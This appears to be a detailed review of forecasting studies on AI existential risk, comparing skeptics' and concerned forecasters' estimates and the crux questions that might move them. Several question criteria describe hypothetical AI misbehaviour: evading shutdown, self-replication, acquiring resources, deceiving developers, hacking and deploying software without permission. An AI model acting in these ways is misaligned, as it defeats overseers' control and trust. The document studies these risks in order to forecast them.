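| Many things would all have to go wrong by 2100 | Yes |
| Killing everyone is hard | Yes |
| Theory deserves limited weight without real examples | Yes |
| Humans will probably solve alignment and control | Broadly |
| There is little evidence that AIs will want to harm large numbers of people | Not as a separate theme |
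| 2100 is too soon for AI that dangerous | Not as a separate theme |
| **Concerned group's case for higher risk** | |
| Many things would all have to go right for humanity to survive | No |
| Past frequencies are a poor guide to such a new technology | Yes |
| AI progress is fast | Yes |
| Instrumental convergence is likely | Yes |
| Alignment is a hard, unsolved problem | Yes |
| Short-term incentives make developers careless | Yes |

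Both groups presented the other side's case well. One skeptic, writing as a concerned forecaster, even complained about the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness". The skeptics attributed to the concerned group the argument that people should be very cautious about extremely dangerous possibilities even when they are unlikely, which the concerned group itself emphasized much less.

The concerned group's summary had no separate heading for the skeptics' doubts about timing and about what goals AI systems would have, although a few individuals touched on both. Elsewhere in their analysis, Rosenberg and colleagues identify these two subjects as major sources of the long-run disagreement.

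The skeptics left out the argument that survival requires many things to go right, which mirrors their own leading argument that extinction requires many steps. One concerned participant called the two ways of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure". A skeptic multiplies the probabilities of the steps that lead to extinction and gets a small number, while a concerned participant does the same with the steps that lead to survival and concludes that survival is unlikely. Four steps at 50% each give about 6% for either outcome. Neither the arithmetic nor an argument about any single step can settle which chain of steps to use.

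The groups also drew on different historical evidence. Skeptics pointed out that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. Concerned participants pointed to the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humans would keep living safely beside something more intelligent.

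Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against the misunderstanding explanation "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" is the better description, because the organisers judged the similarity of the lists themselves and never directly asked participants whether the other side had understood them. A harder test would have mixed real arguments with opponents' summaries and checked whether participants could tell them apart. Seven of the 11 skeptics said they were satisfied with the concerned group, and six of the 11 concerned participants said the same about the skeptics, but some people on each side still complained of being misunderstood. The exercise does fairly convincingly rule out the cruder version of that explanation, in which skeptics give low estimates because nobody has explained the danger to them.

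### A thousand-year view

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also surveyed everyone about a wider range of harms over the next thousand years. The list included extinction through misuse of AI or through an AI's own actions, whether deliberate or not. It also included the loss of half the human population through AI, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale because of AI. The median estimates for at least one of these outcomes were:

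| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of them by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The last row shows the main result. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome, and the skeptics gave 30%. The skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to about 40% because medians of separate answers need not sum to the median for the total. Many skeptics did not consider themselves relaxed about AI. One said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

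The survey both widened the set of harms and extended the deadline. At the start of the project, the concerned group's median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 250 times the skeptics'. For the wider set of harms, it was under five times as high before 2100 and about 1.3 times as high over the whole thousand years. Counting lesser disasters therefore removes most of the disagreement when it is measured as a ratio. The gap in percentage points doesn't shrink when the set of harms is widened, going from about 25 to 27, and falls to 10 only over the longer period.

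The groups agreed closely on some forecasts about AI capabilities. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But when the organisers asked in what year AI would have "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future", the median skeptic said 2450 and the median concerned participant said 2045. Three skeptics answered "never". The organisers didn't ask whether this would be bad, and some participants thought it might not be.

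Skeptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. Some important tasks might keep needing people for a long time, as has happened with self-driving cars, and robots might lag well behind software. Society might also choose not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 without deploying it widely, compared with 4% for the median concerned forecaster.

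The ultimate question stops at 2100, but skeptics expect most of the harm from AI to come later. If an accident in the 2020s suggested that dangerous AI was coming much sooner than they had thought, it could multiply their estimate of the risk this century while barely changing their estimate for the next thousand years.

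## Which near-term events each side said would move it

Of the 37 crux questions in the 2023 debate, 11 concerned incidents. They covered nine kinds of event, because the organisers asked participants about two of them twice, first as a ten-minute "flash" question and later in depth. Each event had to happen by 2030 to count.

| Question | What would have to happen |
|---|---|
| Warning shot | An AI system causes more than 10,000 deaths, or over $10 billion of damage, within three days |
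| Escalating warning shots (flash and in-depth) | AI kills at least 10,000 people or does $1 billion of damage in three days. Within three years of that, it kills at least 100,000 or does $10 billion of damage in three days |
| Evaluator's finding (flash and in-depth) | A group that tests AI for dangerous abilities concludes that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid shutdown |
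| AI writes AI | An AI, unprompted, writes software that is better at writing AI software, and deploys it without permission |
| Instrumental convergence | At least four peer-reviewed examples, in different domains, show AI models independently pursuing subgoals such as self-preservation |
| Power-seeking | A large leading model seeks power in a significant, concrete case, showing that it can deceive human experts for a sustained period |
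| Power-seeking shutdown | Developers try to disable a system that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power, for example by hacking, copying itself or taking over a bank account |
| Election influence | An AI, without human direction, intentionally changes or heavily influences the result of a democratic election |
| Cyberattacks | At least half of the ten costliest cyberattacks rely on AI, and a cybersecurity breach kills or injures at least 100 people |

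The damage thresholds are much easier to reach than the death thresholds. Rosenberg and colleagues summarise the escalating warning shots as AI killing large and increasing numbers of people, but two expensive cyberattacks that killed nobody would also meet the wording. For the in-depth version, the organisers excluded stock market losses from damage. A panel must also agree that the harm would not have crossed the threshold without advances in AI since 2022. Drone strikes in Ukraine would fail that test. A terrorist attack with a bioweapon that only advanced AI made possible would pass, so the question covers misuse by people as well as AI systems acting on their own.

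Each cell below gives the concerned group's median, then the skeptics'. The rank orders the 37 questions by value of information (VOI), with 1 as the most informative.

| Question | Chance of the event | Risk estimate if it happens | Risk estimate if it doesn't | VOI rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning shot | 17% / 3% | 32% / 0.25% | 22% / 0.10% | 7 / 14 |
| Escalating warning shots, flash | 9% / 0.2% | 37% / 0.32% | 23.3% / 0.10% | 18 / 15 |
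| Escalating warning shots, in-depth | 5% / 0.25% | 17% / 1.30% | 23.4% / 0.10% | 17 / 9 |
| Evaluator's finding, flash | 40% / 1% | 20% / 0.25% | 12% / 0.15% | 5 / 17 |
| Evaluator's finding, in-depth | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1.00% | 22.8% / 0.10% | 4 / 8 |
| AI writes AI | 10% / 2% | 30% / 0.21% | 20.7% / 0.10% | 12 / 7 |
| Instrumental convergence | 65% / 14% | 21% / 0.15% | 21% / 0.10% | joint last / joint last |
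| Power-seeking | 15% / 5% | 18% / 0.22% | 21.3% / 0.10% | 26 / 10 |
| Power-seeking shutdown | 30% / 5% | 30% / 0.20% | 17.8% / 0.12% | 14 / 4 |
| Election influence | 2% / 0.3% | 20% / 1.00% | 20.9% / 0.10% | 28 / 3 |
| Cyberattacks | 20% / 10% | 21% / 0.12% | 21% / 0.10% | 30 / joint last |

Only the evaluator's finding scored fairly high with both groups. Its in-depth version had a median percent of maximum (POM) of 1.35% for the concerned group and 0.90% for skeptics. No other kind of incident reached 0.5% in either group.

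The figures in a row may come from different people, so they may not fit the formula that links them. Participants also changed their overall estimates during the study, according to the notes in *adversarial-collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's public data and code package. Only five to eight concerned participants answered each flash question about an incident.

One participant's answers can determine a group's median. Five of the seven concerned participants who answered the power-seeking question would worry more if the event happened, but the group's median estimate is lower with the event than without it. Both medians match the answers of one participant who would worry less, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Zoe.

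Such figures can be unstable. For the escalating warning shots, the concerned group's median estimate after the event was 37% in the flash version, making it one of the most alarming events on the list, but 17% in the in-depth version, making it reassuring. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as a sign that conditional forecasts may not be robust. Longer thought may explain some of the change, but only eight concerned participants answered the flash version and seven the in-depth one. Individual in-depth answers ran from 6% to 90%, so one or two people could shift the median a long way.

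To test how much the VOI ranks depended on who happened to take part, the organisers repeatedly drew random groups of 11 from the participants, in which the same person could appear more than once. The concerned group's top two questions stayed near the top. Much of the skeptics' ranking was noise, so the difference between ranks 4 and 10 in their column means little.

### An evaluator finds dangerous abilities

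Rosenberg and colleagues call the evaluator question "ARC Evals", after the former name of METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests whether leading AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. For a "yes", METR or a project with similar aims must conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can make detailed, workable plans for copying themselves without human help, obtain the resources they need to run and replicate, and resist attempts to shut them down outside a controlled environment. The evidence must come from real-world conditions or from tests that closely simulate them.

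All 22 participants answered the in-depth version. The concerned group gave probabilities from 3% to 60%. The skeptics gave probabilities from 0.0001% to 25%, and eight of the 11 were at 4% or lower. If the answer turned out to be "yes", nine skeptics would worry more and two wouldn't change their estimates. In the concerned group, eight would worry more and three would worry less.

The skeptics' median after a "yes" is 1%, ten times their usual 0.1%. That comparison exaggerates how far a typical skeptic would move, because some skeptics were already near or above 1%. Flint, for example, would go only from 1.1% to 1.3%. Elsewhere, Rosenberg and colleagues give the skeptics' median update as a rise from 0.1% to 0.25%, which is a better guide. Two skeptics would move much further, Gus from 0.5% to 5% and Kim from 0.02% to 5%.

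#### How the gap shrinks by 5%

To see whether the question would bring the groups together, the organisers calculated its value of discrimination (VOD) for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The median pair was Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate today | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk estimate after a "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
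| Risk estimate after a "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Chance of a "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |

The compromise between their probabilities of a "yes" is 22.2%. With that weighting, the expected disagreement falls by 5.35% on a logarithmic measure, which Rosenberg and colleagues express as a gap narrowing from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points. A plain weighted average of the two later gaps is about 21.7 points, so the expected narrowing is roughly one point by either calculation.

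All of that narrowing comes from the possibility that evaluators don't find the abilities, which would lower Yael's estimate toward Blake's. If they did find them, the gap would widen, because Yael's estimate would rise by almost eight points and Blake's would barely move. The group medians would also converge mainly because concerned participants became less worried. Skeptics would react to such a finding but gave it only a 1% chance, while the median concerned participant would drop from 25% to 22.8% if years of further progress passed without one.

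Yael has no reason to expect even this much convergence. With Yael's own 31.5% chance of a "yes", the possible rise and fall cancel out, as they must for a consistent forecaster, and the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. With Blake's 15%, the gap shrinks to about 20.9. The predicted 5% convergence therefore depends on giving some weight to Blake's lower estimate.

Still, no other question did better across the two groups. One version or the other was the most unifying question for 49 of the 121 pairs, while the next best, "AI writes AI", ranked first for seven. For some pairs the effect was much larger. Riley, a concerned participant whose forecast was 30%, gave the finding a 55% chance and would drop to 23.9% without it. Flint gave the finding a 1% chance. The question would remove 23% of the disagreement between them. Other pairs expected no change, and a few would end up further apart.

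#### Why the same finding alarms some people and reassures others

Gus thought the finding would mean that developers were building systems that were hard to control and on their way to acting independently. Kim called an AGI virus "an incredibly scary thing" and imagined one careless or resentful person setting it loose. James was the only skeptic who thought the three abilities were unlikely to be very dangerous. He reasoned that models might have them only barely, that nothing in the question required an AI to hurt anyone, and that people would probably respond by strengthening safeguards.

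Some in the concerned group would worry more because they thought the finding would mean dangerous AI was arriving sooner. Zoe would be slightly reassured because evaluators would have done their job well enough to catch the behaviour by 2030. Riley thought a finding would mean the danger was closer but would also make an adequate policy response more likely.

Ume made the biggest update, from 60% down to 3%. Ume thought a badly misaligned system clever enough to pass such a test would usually be too clever to reveal itself, while an aligned one would show its abilities on request. Most of Ume's 6% chance of a "yes" therefore came from worlds in which developers had already solved the alignment problem. This argument implies that a frightening demonstration can be evidence that the system is aligned, but only if capable, misaligned systems nearly always hide, which few participants assumed.

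#### Objections to the wording

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary was unsure what it means for a model to avoid shutdown "in the wild". The model might only need to rent servers from several cloud companies and start a new copy whenever someone deleted an old one, or it might have to break into secure private computing clusters and run there in a decentralised way. The reader thought the harder version would take a team of human engineers, because the most advanced models need specialised hardware, and that it was far more demanding than the other two abilities.

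Under the resolution criteria, evaluators decide what counts as effective by their own standards, and a panel steps in if several projects disagree. Participants still had to guess how strict these judges would be. Zoe assumed that cloud companies' logs would expose any copies, so the AI would have to hack into other machines, which seemed hard. Ash, a skeptic, thought a model might meet the conditions in an underwhelming way. Blake said the question was partly about what a safety organisation would conclude, and would have given a far lower probability to a model doing these things unprompted in the real world. That helps explain why Blake thought a "yes" was fairly likely but would hardly react to it.

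Another objection in the comments on the summary was that the debate's focus on extinction might be misleading, since the commenter thought extremely bad outcomes from AI were perhaps five times as likely as extinction. But the ultimate question also covered unrecoverable collapse, and the groups remained far apart, at 32% and 1%, on whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity. The objection applies more strongly to the cruxes, because participants said only how each event would change their estimate of existential catastrophe. An incident that made them expect many more lesser disasters could still score zero.

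### Red flags and reassuring events

Rosenberg and colleagues list three red flags for skeptics, all of them incidents: the escalating warning shots, the evaluator's finding, and an AI influencing an election. The skeptics' medians conditional on these events were 1.3%, 1% and 1%. (The discussion of red flags gives 1.5% for the election instead.) Skeptics mostly expected AI to do little serious harm by 2030 and society to respond well to early signs of trouble, so a pair of escalating disasters would suggest they were wrong about both.

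Even so, the median skeptic put the risk after the escalating disasters at only 1.3%. Someone with an overall estimate of 0.1% who gives an event a 0.25% chance could, without contradiction, put the risk after it as high as 40%. James compared society to an immune system: people would react to something bad, so harm done by an AI was not enough to raise the forecast. On this view, a deadly accident shows that AI is dangerous but also prompts people to contain the danger.

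The concerned group's leading red flag was an official war lasting at least a year between two of the United States, China, the European Union and Russia. The group's median estimate would then be 40%, even though the event isn't directly related to AI. The organisers also looked for events that would greatly reassure people. This table also lists the concerned group's median first.

| Event by 2030 | Chance | Risk estimate if it happens |
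|---|---|---|
| Experts chosen by the concerned group agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.10% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers say their risk estimate has halved | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% |
| Someone builds a capable language model that provably never describes violence | 10% / 5% | 8% / 0.10% |
| Countries enforce a pause in AI research of at least six months | 5% / 3% | 9% / 0.09% |
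| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level or below | 12% / 5% | 10% / 0.05% |

Several concerned participants said the model that never describes violence would move them, though they didn't care much about the violence itself. The question also required robust theoretical reasoning that the model would behave this way for any input, and they thought nobody could supply that without understanding language models far better than anyone did in 2023.

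A collapse in investment would reassure skeptics the most, halving their median estimate. A slowdown would make them more confident that AI will not become a serious threat to humanity by 2100.

### Different evidence for each side

The two groups' lists of top questions resolving by 2030 overlapped only in that both included a question about whether the group's own peers would change their minds. Of the concerned group's top five questions, two were about the evaluator's finding, and the other three were about alignment researchers' opinions, a solution to alignment, and a war between major powers.

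The skeptics' top five questions included lethal technology, election influence and the shutdown of a power-seeking system. The lethal technology question was whether 20 top superforecasters would give at least a 90% chance that a technology capable of killing everyone would exist by 2100. The median skeptic's forecast would be 0.75% if they did and 0.19% if they didn't, which fits the skeptics' argument that killing every human is extremely hard. The median concerned participant's forecast would stay at 25% either way, presumably because they already expected an advanced AI to find a method.

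Skeptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments about power-seeking, so they wanted evidence such as a real system that its makers had to shut down. The concerned group already accepted much of the theory, so they would learn less from seeing one.

Incidents had low VOI scores for skeptics partly because skeptics thought them unlikely. The organisers recalculated the scores using the skeptics' own conditional forecasts but the concerned group's probabilities for the events. Among the skeptics' questions, the evaluator's finding then rose from eighth place to second, and its median VOI became about 120 times as large. The in-depth escalating warning shots question rose from ninth to fifth, and power-seeking from tenth to sixth. If the concerned group's probabilities are right, skeptics will have much more to learn from incidents than they expect.

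#### When peers change their minds

The skeptics' most informative question was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament, surveyed again in 2030, would put the risk at 5% or more. Its median POM was 1.15% for skeptics and 0.43% for the concerned group. The concerned group's most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether at least three of the alignment researchers Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah would say their estimates had halved. Its POM was 2.43% for the concerned group and zero for the median skeptic. Gus said the researchers "seem to think very differently to me", and would want to know why they had changed their minds.

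Participants might just follow their peers. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants treated a change of mind among their peers as a sign of important new evidence, which they too would find convincing. Either way, such questions are poor guides to which events matter, because they don't identify what would have persuaded the peers. Nine of the 11 skeptics were also superforecasters from the 2022 tournament, so they were partly predicting their own views. The superforecaster question also produced the most unusable answers. The organisers dropped four sets of forecasts on it, and only seven skeptics remain in the results.

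#### Economic and capability milestones

Six questions had no value of information for the median member of either group:

- US economic growth averaging at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030
- AI systems writing five academic review articles and five top-ten phone apps on their own
- a US requirement to test AI systems before release
- a large partisan gap in concern about AI
- published examples of instrumental convergence
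- agreement among experts in other fields that most sufficiently intelligent agents would seek resources and self-preservation

Participants pointed out that the American economy had grown at over 4% a year in the late 1990s, so a repeat would not be very surprising. Many also saw no clear connection between growth and extinction. The question about reliable, bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines scored little better. Both groups thought such code likely, at 65% and 70%, but the question scored under 0.5% of the maximum with the concerned group and zero with skeptics.

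A zero can reflect a badly worded question rather than an unimportant subject. Both groups considered instrumental convergence central to the argument, but Ume thought four examples would be easy to produce, Gus had already reviewed a paper that claimed to have one, and Wesley complained that everything depended on who judged them. The cyberattack question was also badly worded, because it combined two conditions and the deadly breach did not have to involve AI. Eve, a skeptic at 3%, gave it a 15% chance and would have stayed at 3% if it had happened.

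Explosive growth was an exception, though its deadline was 2070. The question was whether world output would exceed its previous record by 15% in a single year. It was the concerned group's most informative question, with a POM of 8.93%. If such growth happened, ten people across both groups would worry more, eight would worry less and four wouldn't change their estimates. Vincent's estimate would rise to 60%, because an AI useful enough to transform the economy would probably be powerful enough to destroy the world. Stella's would fall to 1%, because only production under human control counted, so such growth would show that people could control very capable systems.

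### Events that would widen the disagreement

The question about the five alignment researchers was also the one most likely to widen the gap between the groups. In its median pair, Riley started at 30% and Claire at one in a billion. Riley would fall to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates and rise to 33.8% if they didn't, while Claire would stay the same either way. Since both thought the researchers were unlikely to halve their estimates, the expected gap grows from 30 points to about 33.

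The same arithmetic applies to good news as to the evaluator's finding, which was bad news. The skeptic generally gives the event a lower chance than the concerned participant does and moves little in absolute terms, so the result depends mostly on how the concerned participant reacts when the event does not occur. If a feared event fails to occur, that person becomes less worried and the gap shrinks. If a hoped-for event fails to occur, they become more worried and the gap grows. This explains why a pause, a fall in investment and a solution to alignment are all among the cruxes expected to widen disagreement. The escalating warning shots were slightly unifying in the flash version, where the median concerned participant found them alarming, but slightly divisive in the in-depth version, where that group's median fell.

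AI regulation shows the same pattern, which is another reason to distrust quick answers. The organisers used a list of 12 ideas for American AI policy that Luke Muehlhauser had published at Open Philanthropy. The flash question required the government to adopt at least four of them, and the concerned group gave that a 65% chance while the skeptics gave it 15%. Its VOD was −7.1% of the maximum, the second most divisive result. The in-depth question required at least five, which is harder, yet the skeptics' median probability rose to 50% while the concerned group's fell to 36%. Once the skeptics no longer gave regulation a lower probability than the concerned group did, the expected divergence disappeared.

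### Why the expected updates were small

The simplest explanation Rosenberg and colleagues give is that cruxes resolving by 2030 cover about seven of the 77 years up to 2100, so participants could expect most of the relevant evidence to come later. But thinking about those seven years may still expose an inconsistency in a forecast. One skeptic guessed that events before 2030 had about a 50% chance of changing their forecast, almost certainly upwards. They realised this meant their present forecast was too low, and multiplied it by ten.

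The ceiling on conditional forecasts also limits people who start with estimates as low as the skeptics' were. It explains why the skeptics' updates had to be small on average, but not why they stayed small for very unlikely events, where much larger updates were mathematically possible. In those cases, the skeptics judged that humanity would probably survive even if AI had already caused a disaster. The ceiling also doesn't explain the concerned group's updates, because their estimates had plenty of room to move.

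The organisers may have missed the best questions, and they invited readers to find better ones. The Forecasting Research Institute doubts that any single question could settle a large disagreement, because if one existed, people would already disagree less. That doesn't quite follow, because an event can settle a great deal between people who disagree only about whether it will happen, like Alice and Bob in the AGI example. The results are stronger evidence against such a question. The groups gave very different chances to several incidents, including the evaluator's finding, but they would also react very differently if those incidents happened.

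Some of that difference may come from people imagining different events. Kim's answer about the evaluator's finding depended on whether it was "real" or a toy result that passed some researchers' threshold. James imagined a model that only just qualified. Tighter wording would help, but *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes a problem that would remain. People divide the world into different basic concepts, so two questions that are nearly the same to one person may be separate and vital to another. Someone who cares only about whether AI systems can escape human control might treat the evaluator's finding and the power-seeking shutdown as one piece of evidence. The essay suggests having people forecast on each other's sets of questions to see whether they disagree about the probabilities, the importance of each event or the links between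 them.

Group medians also make the effect of events look smaller than it was for individuals. No question resolving by 2030 had a median POM above 2.43% in either group, but the average POM for each person's own best question was 11% in the concerned group and 16.5% among skeptics. Many participants could name an event they would learn a lot from, but they named different ones, and people in the concerned group often disagreed about whether the same event would be good or bad news.

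## How expert interviews were turned into questions about AI incidents

In a project that ran from May 2022 to October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues individually interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked which events would most change each person's estimates, then wrote forecasting questions based on the answers. The 2023 debate, by contrast, paired opponents to look for cruxes.

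The researchers found experts through recommendations from funders and colleagues. They wanted a mix of views on how soon advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, but most of the experts were worried. Thirteen of the 21 put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. To add some balance, the researchers chose superforecasters with estimates under 10%. Even so, the questions mostly reflect what people worried about AI would look for.

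### An hour with each expert

Each interview was one-to-one and lasted about an hour. The interviewer spent up to ten minutes explaining the process, then asked for the interviewee's current estimate for the ultimate question. The interviewee's main task was then to name an event that could happen by 2030, was at least 10% likely, and would raise that estimate a lot. After brainstorming, the interviewee picked the best idea, or joined several with "and" or "or", and gave a new estimate assuming it had happened. They repeated this for 2050 and 2070, looking for stronger and stronger signs of danger.

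Those dates didn't suit people who expected advanced AI very soon, so interviewers began letting interviewees choose their own. If someone started with a very high estimate, the interviewer sometimes asked for reassuring events instead. Anyone whose interview led to one of the "highest value" questions would receive $1,000.

The 10% rule was meant to exclude dramatic but unlikely events. It only partly worked, because interviewees still tended to propose them. The interviewers also forgot to ask how likely each chosen event was. McCaslin and colleagues regret this, because without those probabilities nobody can calculate the value of information (VOI) from the interviews or check whether an event met the 10% rule.

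Leaving out three incoherent answers from one person, the events multiplied the interviewees' estimates by 1.89 on average, and the middle half of the answers lay between 1.3 and 2. An expert who started at 10% and moved by the average factor would end up at about 19%. That's a modest change for an event chosen because it would make a big difference, though some people had little room to move. An estimate that starts at 40%, for example, can't rise by more than a factor of 2.5.

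### Reading a conditional tree

A conditional tree is a diagram of successive events. It starts at the top with today's estimate for the ultimate question. Each event below has a "yes" branch and a "no" branch, each with a probability, and every path ends in a revised estimate.

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the idea with made-up numbers about an infection. If a person's chance of being infected starts at 4%, learning that they are vaccinated halves it to 2%, and then learning that they have also been exposed multiplies it by 3.5, to 7%. The 3.5 applies to a person already known to be vaccinated, and might be quite different for anyone else. A link in the tree doesn't have to be causal.

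Each interview question has a code made up of two letters for the interviewee and two digits for a year. CX30, CX50 and CX70 therefore come from one person, and together they describe a scenario in three stages. By 2030, AI locks many people out of some important part of their lives, and the response is inadequate. By 2050, powerful AI systems that control things in the physical world have killed people, and the response is inadequate again. By 2070, there is still no aligned AGI. This person was as worried about repeated failures to respond as about the harm itself.

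### From 75 ideas to 13 questions

A team of eight at the Forecasting Research Institute turned the interviewees' ideas, or *prompts*, into questions with resolution criteria. They tried to keep as much of each idea as they could while making the answer checkable. To make the questions informative, they changed thresholds or removed conditions when an event seemed too unlikely or too certain. Removing conditions also simplified the questions.

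McCaslin and colleagues count 75 questions, but their full list marks 15 entries as unfinished, a few because they duplicated others. One unfinished entry would have made a good incident question. It came from an interviewee's suggestion that AI agents trained in normal ways might commonly take mild steps to gain power or preserve themselves, such as giving deceptive answers or interfering with their operators.

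Since 75 questions were too many for careful forecasts, eight superforecasters first gave quick answers, spending about a minute on each. Five colleagues or collaborators familiar with the worried experts' views stood in for them, ranking the questions as they thought those experts would. The organisers then used several criteria to pick a varied set of 13 questions for the main survey.

| Question | Deadline | Why the organisers included it |
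|---|---|---|
| Administrative disempowerment (CX30) | 2030 | Best at narrowing disagreement |
| Deceptive AI (ZD30) | 2030 | Fairly informative for both groups |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible (CQ30) | 2030 | Superforecasters' top choice |
| Revenue from deep learning keeps doubling (VL30) | 2030 | Stand-ins' top choice |
| AI arms race with no clear winner (NG30) | 2030 | Stand-ins' second choice |
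| AI buys goods on its own (EX30) | 2030 | Random pick from the bottom half |
| AI passes a long Turing test | 2030 | Popular on Metaculus |
| AI matches graduate students in an exam | 2040 | Popular on Metaculus |
| Shutdown after power-seeking (ZA50) | 2050 | Superforecasters' top choice |
| AI does executives' jobs, or research productivity soars (EX50) | 2050 | Stand-ins' top choice |
| Social institutions decline (HS50) | 2050 | Random pick from the bottom half |
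| High spending on AI, little attention to safety (VL70) | 2070 | Stand-ins' second choice |
| No aligned AGI (CX70) | 2070 | Best at narrowing disagreement |

Eleven of the 13 questions came from the interviews, and only three of those (CX30, ZD30 and ZA50) were about incidents. The organisers later added two more questions from the interviews, CX50 and HB30, in a follow-up survey that only superforecasters answered. CX50 is about a disaster that kills more than a million people, and HB30 is about AI in nuclear weapons systems.

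The filtering was not very reliable. The same superforecasters later spent about 20 minutes on each question in the main survey, and for the questions resolving by 2030, the correlation between their quick and slow VOI scores was 0.03. The two months between the surveys and changes to some of the wording may explain part of the difference. Their scores for the later questions were much more consistent. CX50 had the highest average score of the later questions in the quick round but was not selected, probably because the organisers ranked questions by the median and one person's answers had produced most of that average.

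The stand-ins' preferences were also a poor guide to the experts'. Among the 2030 questions, the ones the stand-ins preferred tended to rank lower with the experts. The experts ranked EX30 second, though it was one of the two questions picked at random from the bottom half. Their ranking is also uncertain, because only four to six experts answered each question. Most of the interview questions about accidents were left out of the main survey, but that doesn't necessarily mean they were bad questions.

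### Administrative disempowerment by 2030 (CX30)

For a "yes", AI systems must do at least one of these things in a single country by 2030:

- keep at least 1% of the population from some or all of their financial assets for a year, or block domestic access to assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP for a year
- prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens of a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election
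- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months, for example through flight bans or cancelled passports
- restrict more than 10% of the population's access to the internet, or to legal parts of it, for three months
- legally bar more than 5% of citizens from certain housing or jobs for a year

The question writers gave real figures for comparison. British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/20 for reasons linked to possible financial crime. That is more than one account for every hundred residents, but the criteria also require AI to be responsible and the freeze to last a year. About 2.5% of voting-age Americans can't vote because of a criminal conviction, which is half the threshold for elections.

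The interviewee had imagined many people losing control of their own lives in some important area, "causing significant harm", followed by an inadequate response such as a clumsy workaround or security theatre. The written question leaves out the response. It also doesn't require the AI to act against its operators' wishes, so it could resolve "yes" if a government used AI to block a popular, legal website for three months.

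One user commenting on Manifold's lightly edited version, *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, thought the criteria were far from what the name suggests. To that user, "administrative disempowerment" sounded more like an AI taking over a national government through blackmail, wealth or force. A forecaster who relies on the title may therefore imagine something much worse than the event that resolves the question.

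### Deceptive AI by 2030 (ZD30)

This prompt was about an AI system that does something bad or deceptive once it is in use, after which an analysis finds that "it wasn't a mistake". The written question can resolve "yes" in any of three ways:

- An AI from one of the top three laboratories does something its designers didn't intend, and an official or company inquiry reports that it deceived, or may have deceived, its developers or the people deploying it.
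- An AI from one of those laboratories takes an unintended action that causes at least $10,000 of damage, and a panel of experts concludes that it was hiding or misrepresenting its plans.
- A top laboratory publicly reports that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively or intentionally misrepresented its goals.

The $10,000 threshold is lower than the average cost of a non-fatal workplace injury to a British employer, which is about $14,000. The third route is even easier to satisfy because it requires neither damage nor a system in use. A laboratory could satisfy it by describing a test in a research paper.

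McCaslin and colleagues summarise ZD30 as a finding of deception "after a costly incident", which fits only the second route. The interviewee's idea was closer to such an incident than to a laboratory test.

### Shutdown after power-seeking by 2050 (ZA50)

ZA50 resolves "yes" if developers try to disable or destroy one of their own AI systems, which must have cost at least $5 million to develop, after it shows at least one kind of power-seeking behaviour. It must do one of the following autonomously:

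- obtain a large amount of computing power
- open or take over a bank account or cryptocurrency wallet
- try to manipulate people into acting on its behalf
- infiltrate the controls of infrastructure or a factory
- acquire, seize or interfere with weapons
- take steps to copy itself, or to get around limits on its activities
- engage in hacking

The 2023 debate used a stricter version, with a $10 million threshold and a 2030 deadline. Even in 2017, training DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero cost an estimated $35 million, so a $5 million threshold doesn't restrict the question to unusually large projects.

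The prompt, "Power-seeking behavior: conflicts that cause you to shut down AI system", describes a conflict between people and an AI system that leads to a shutdown. The criteria require only that the shutdown come after the behaviour. The behaviour doesn't have to cause it, and the AI doesn't have to resist. If an AI agent opened a cryptocurrency wallet while running an errand and its developers switched it off to fix the problem, that would technically count. So would a desperate attempt to stop a system that had seized weapons.

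### A million deaths and an ineffectual response by 2050 (CX50)

CX50 has much stricter conditions than the other incident questions. AI systems must cause more than a million deaths in one incident, or in a series of related incidents within a year. A panel of experts must find that the people nominally in control did not intend the deaths. Within the next two years, a panel must also find that the world's response has reduced the chance of a similar disaster in the following three years by less than 10%.

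The interviewee had suggested an AI-caused war, a loss of control over military systems or some other lethal accident, combined with an insufficient policy response to evident harm. CX50 kept the condition about the policy response, unlike CX30, which came from the same interview.

The 10% figure could mean a tenth of the existing risk or ten percentage points. If it means percentage points, the panel would have to call a response ineffectual even if it cut the chance of another disaster from 8% to zero.

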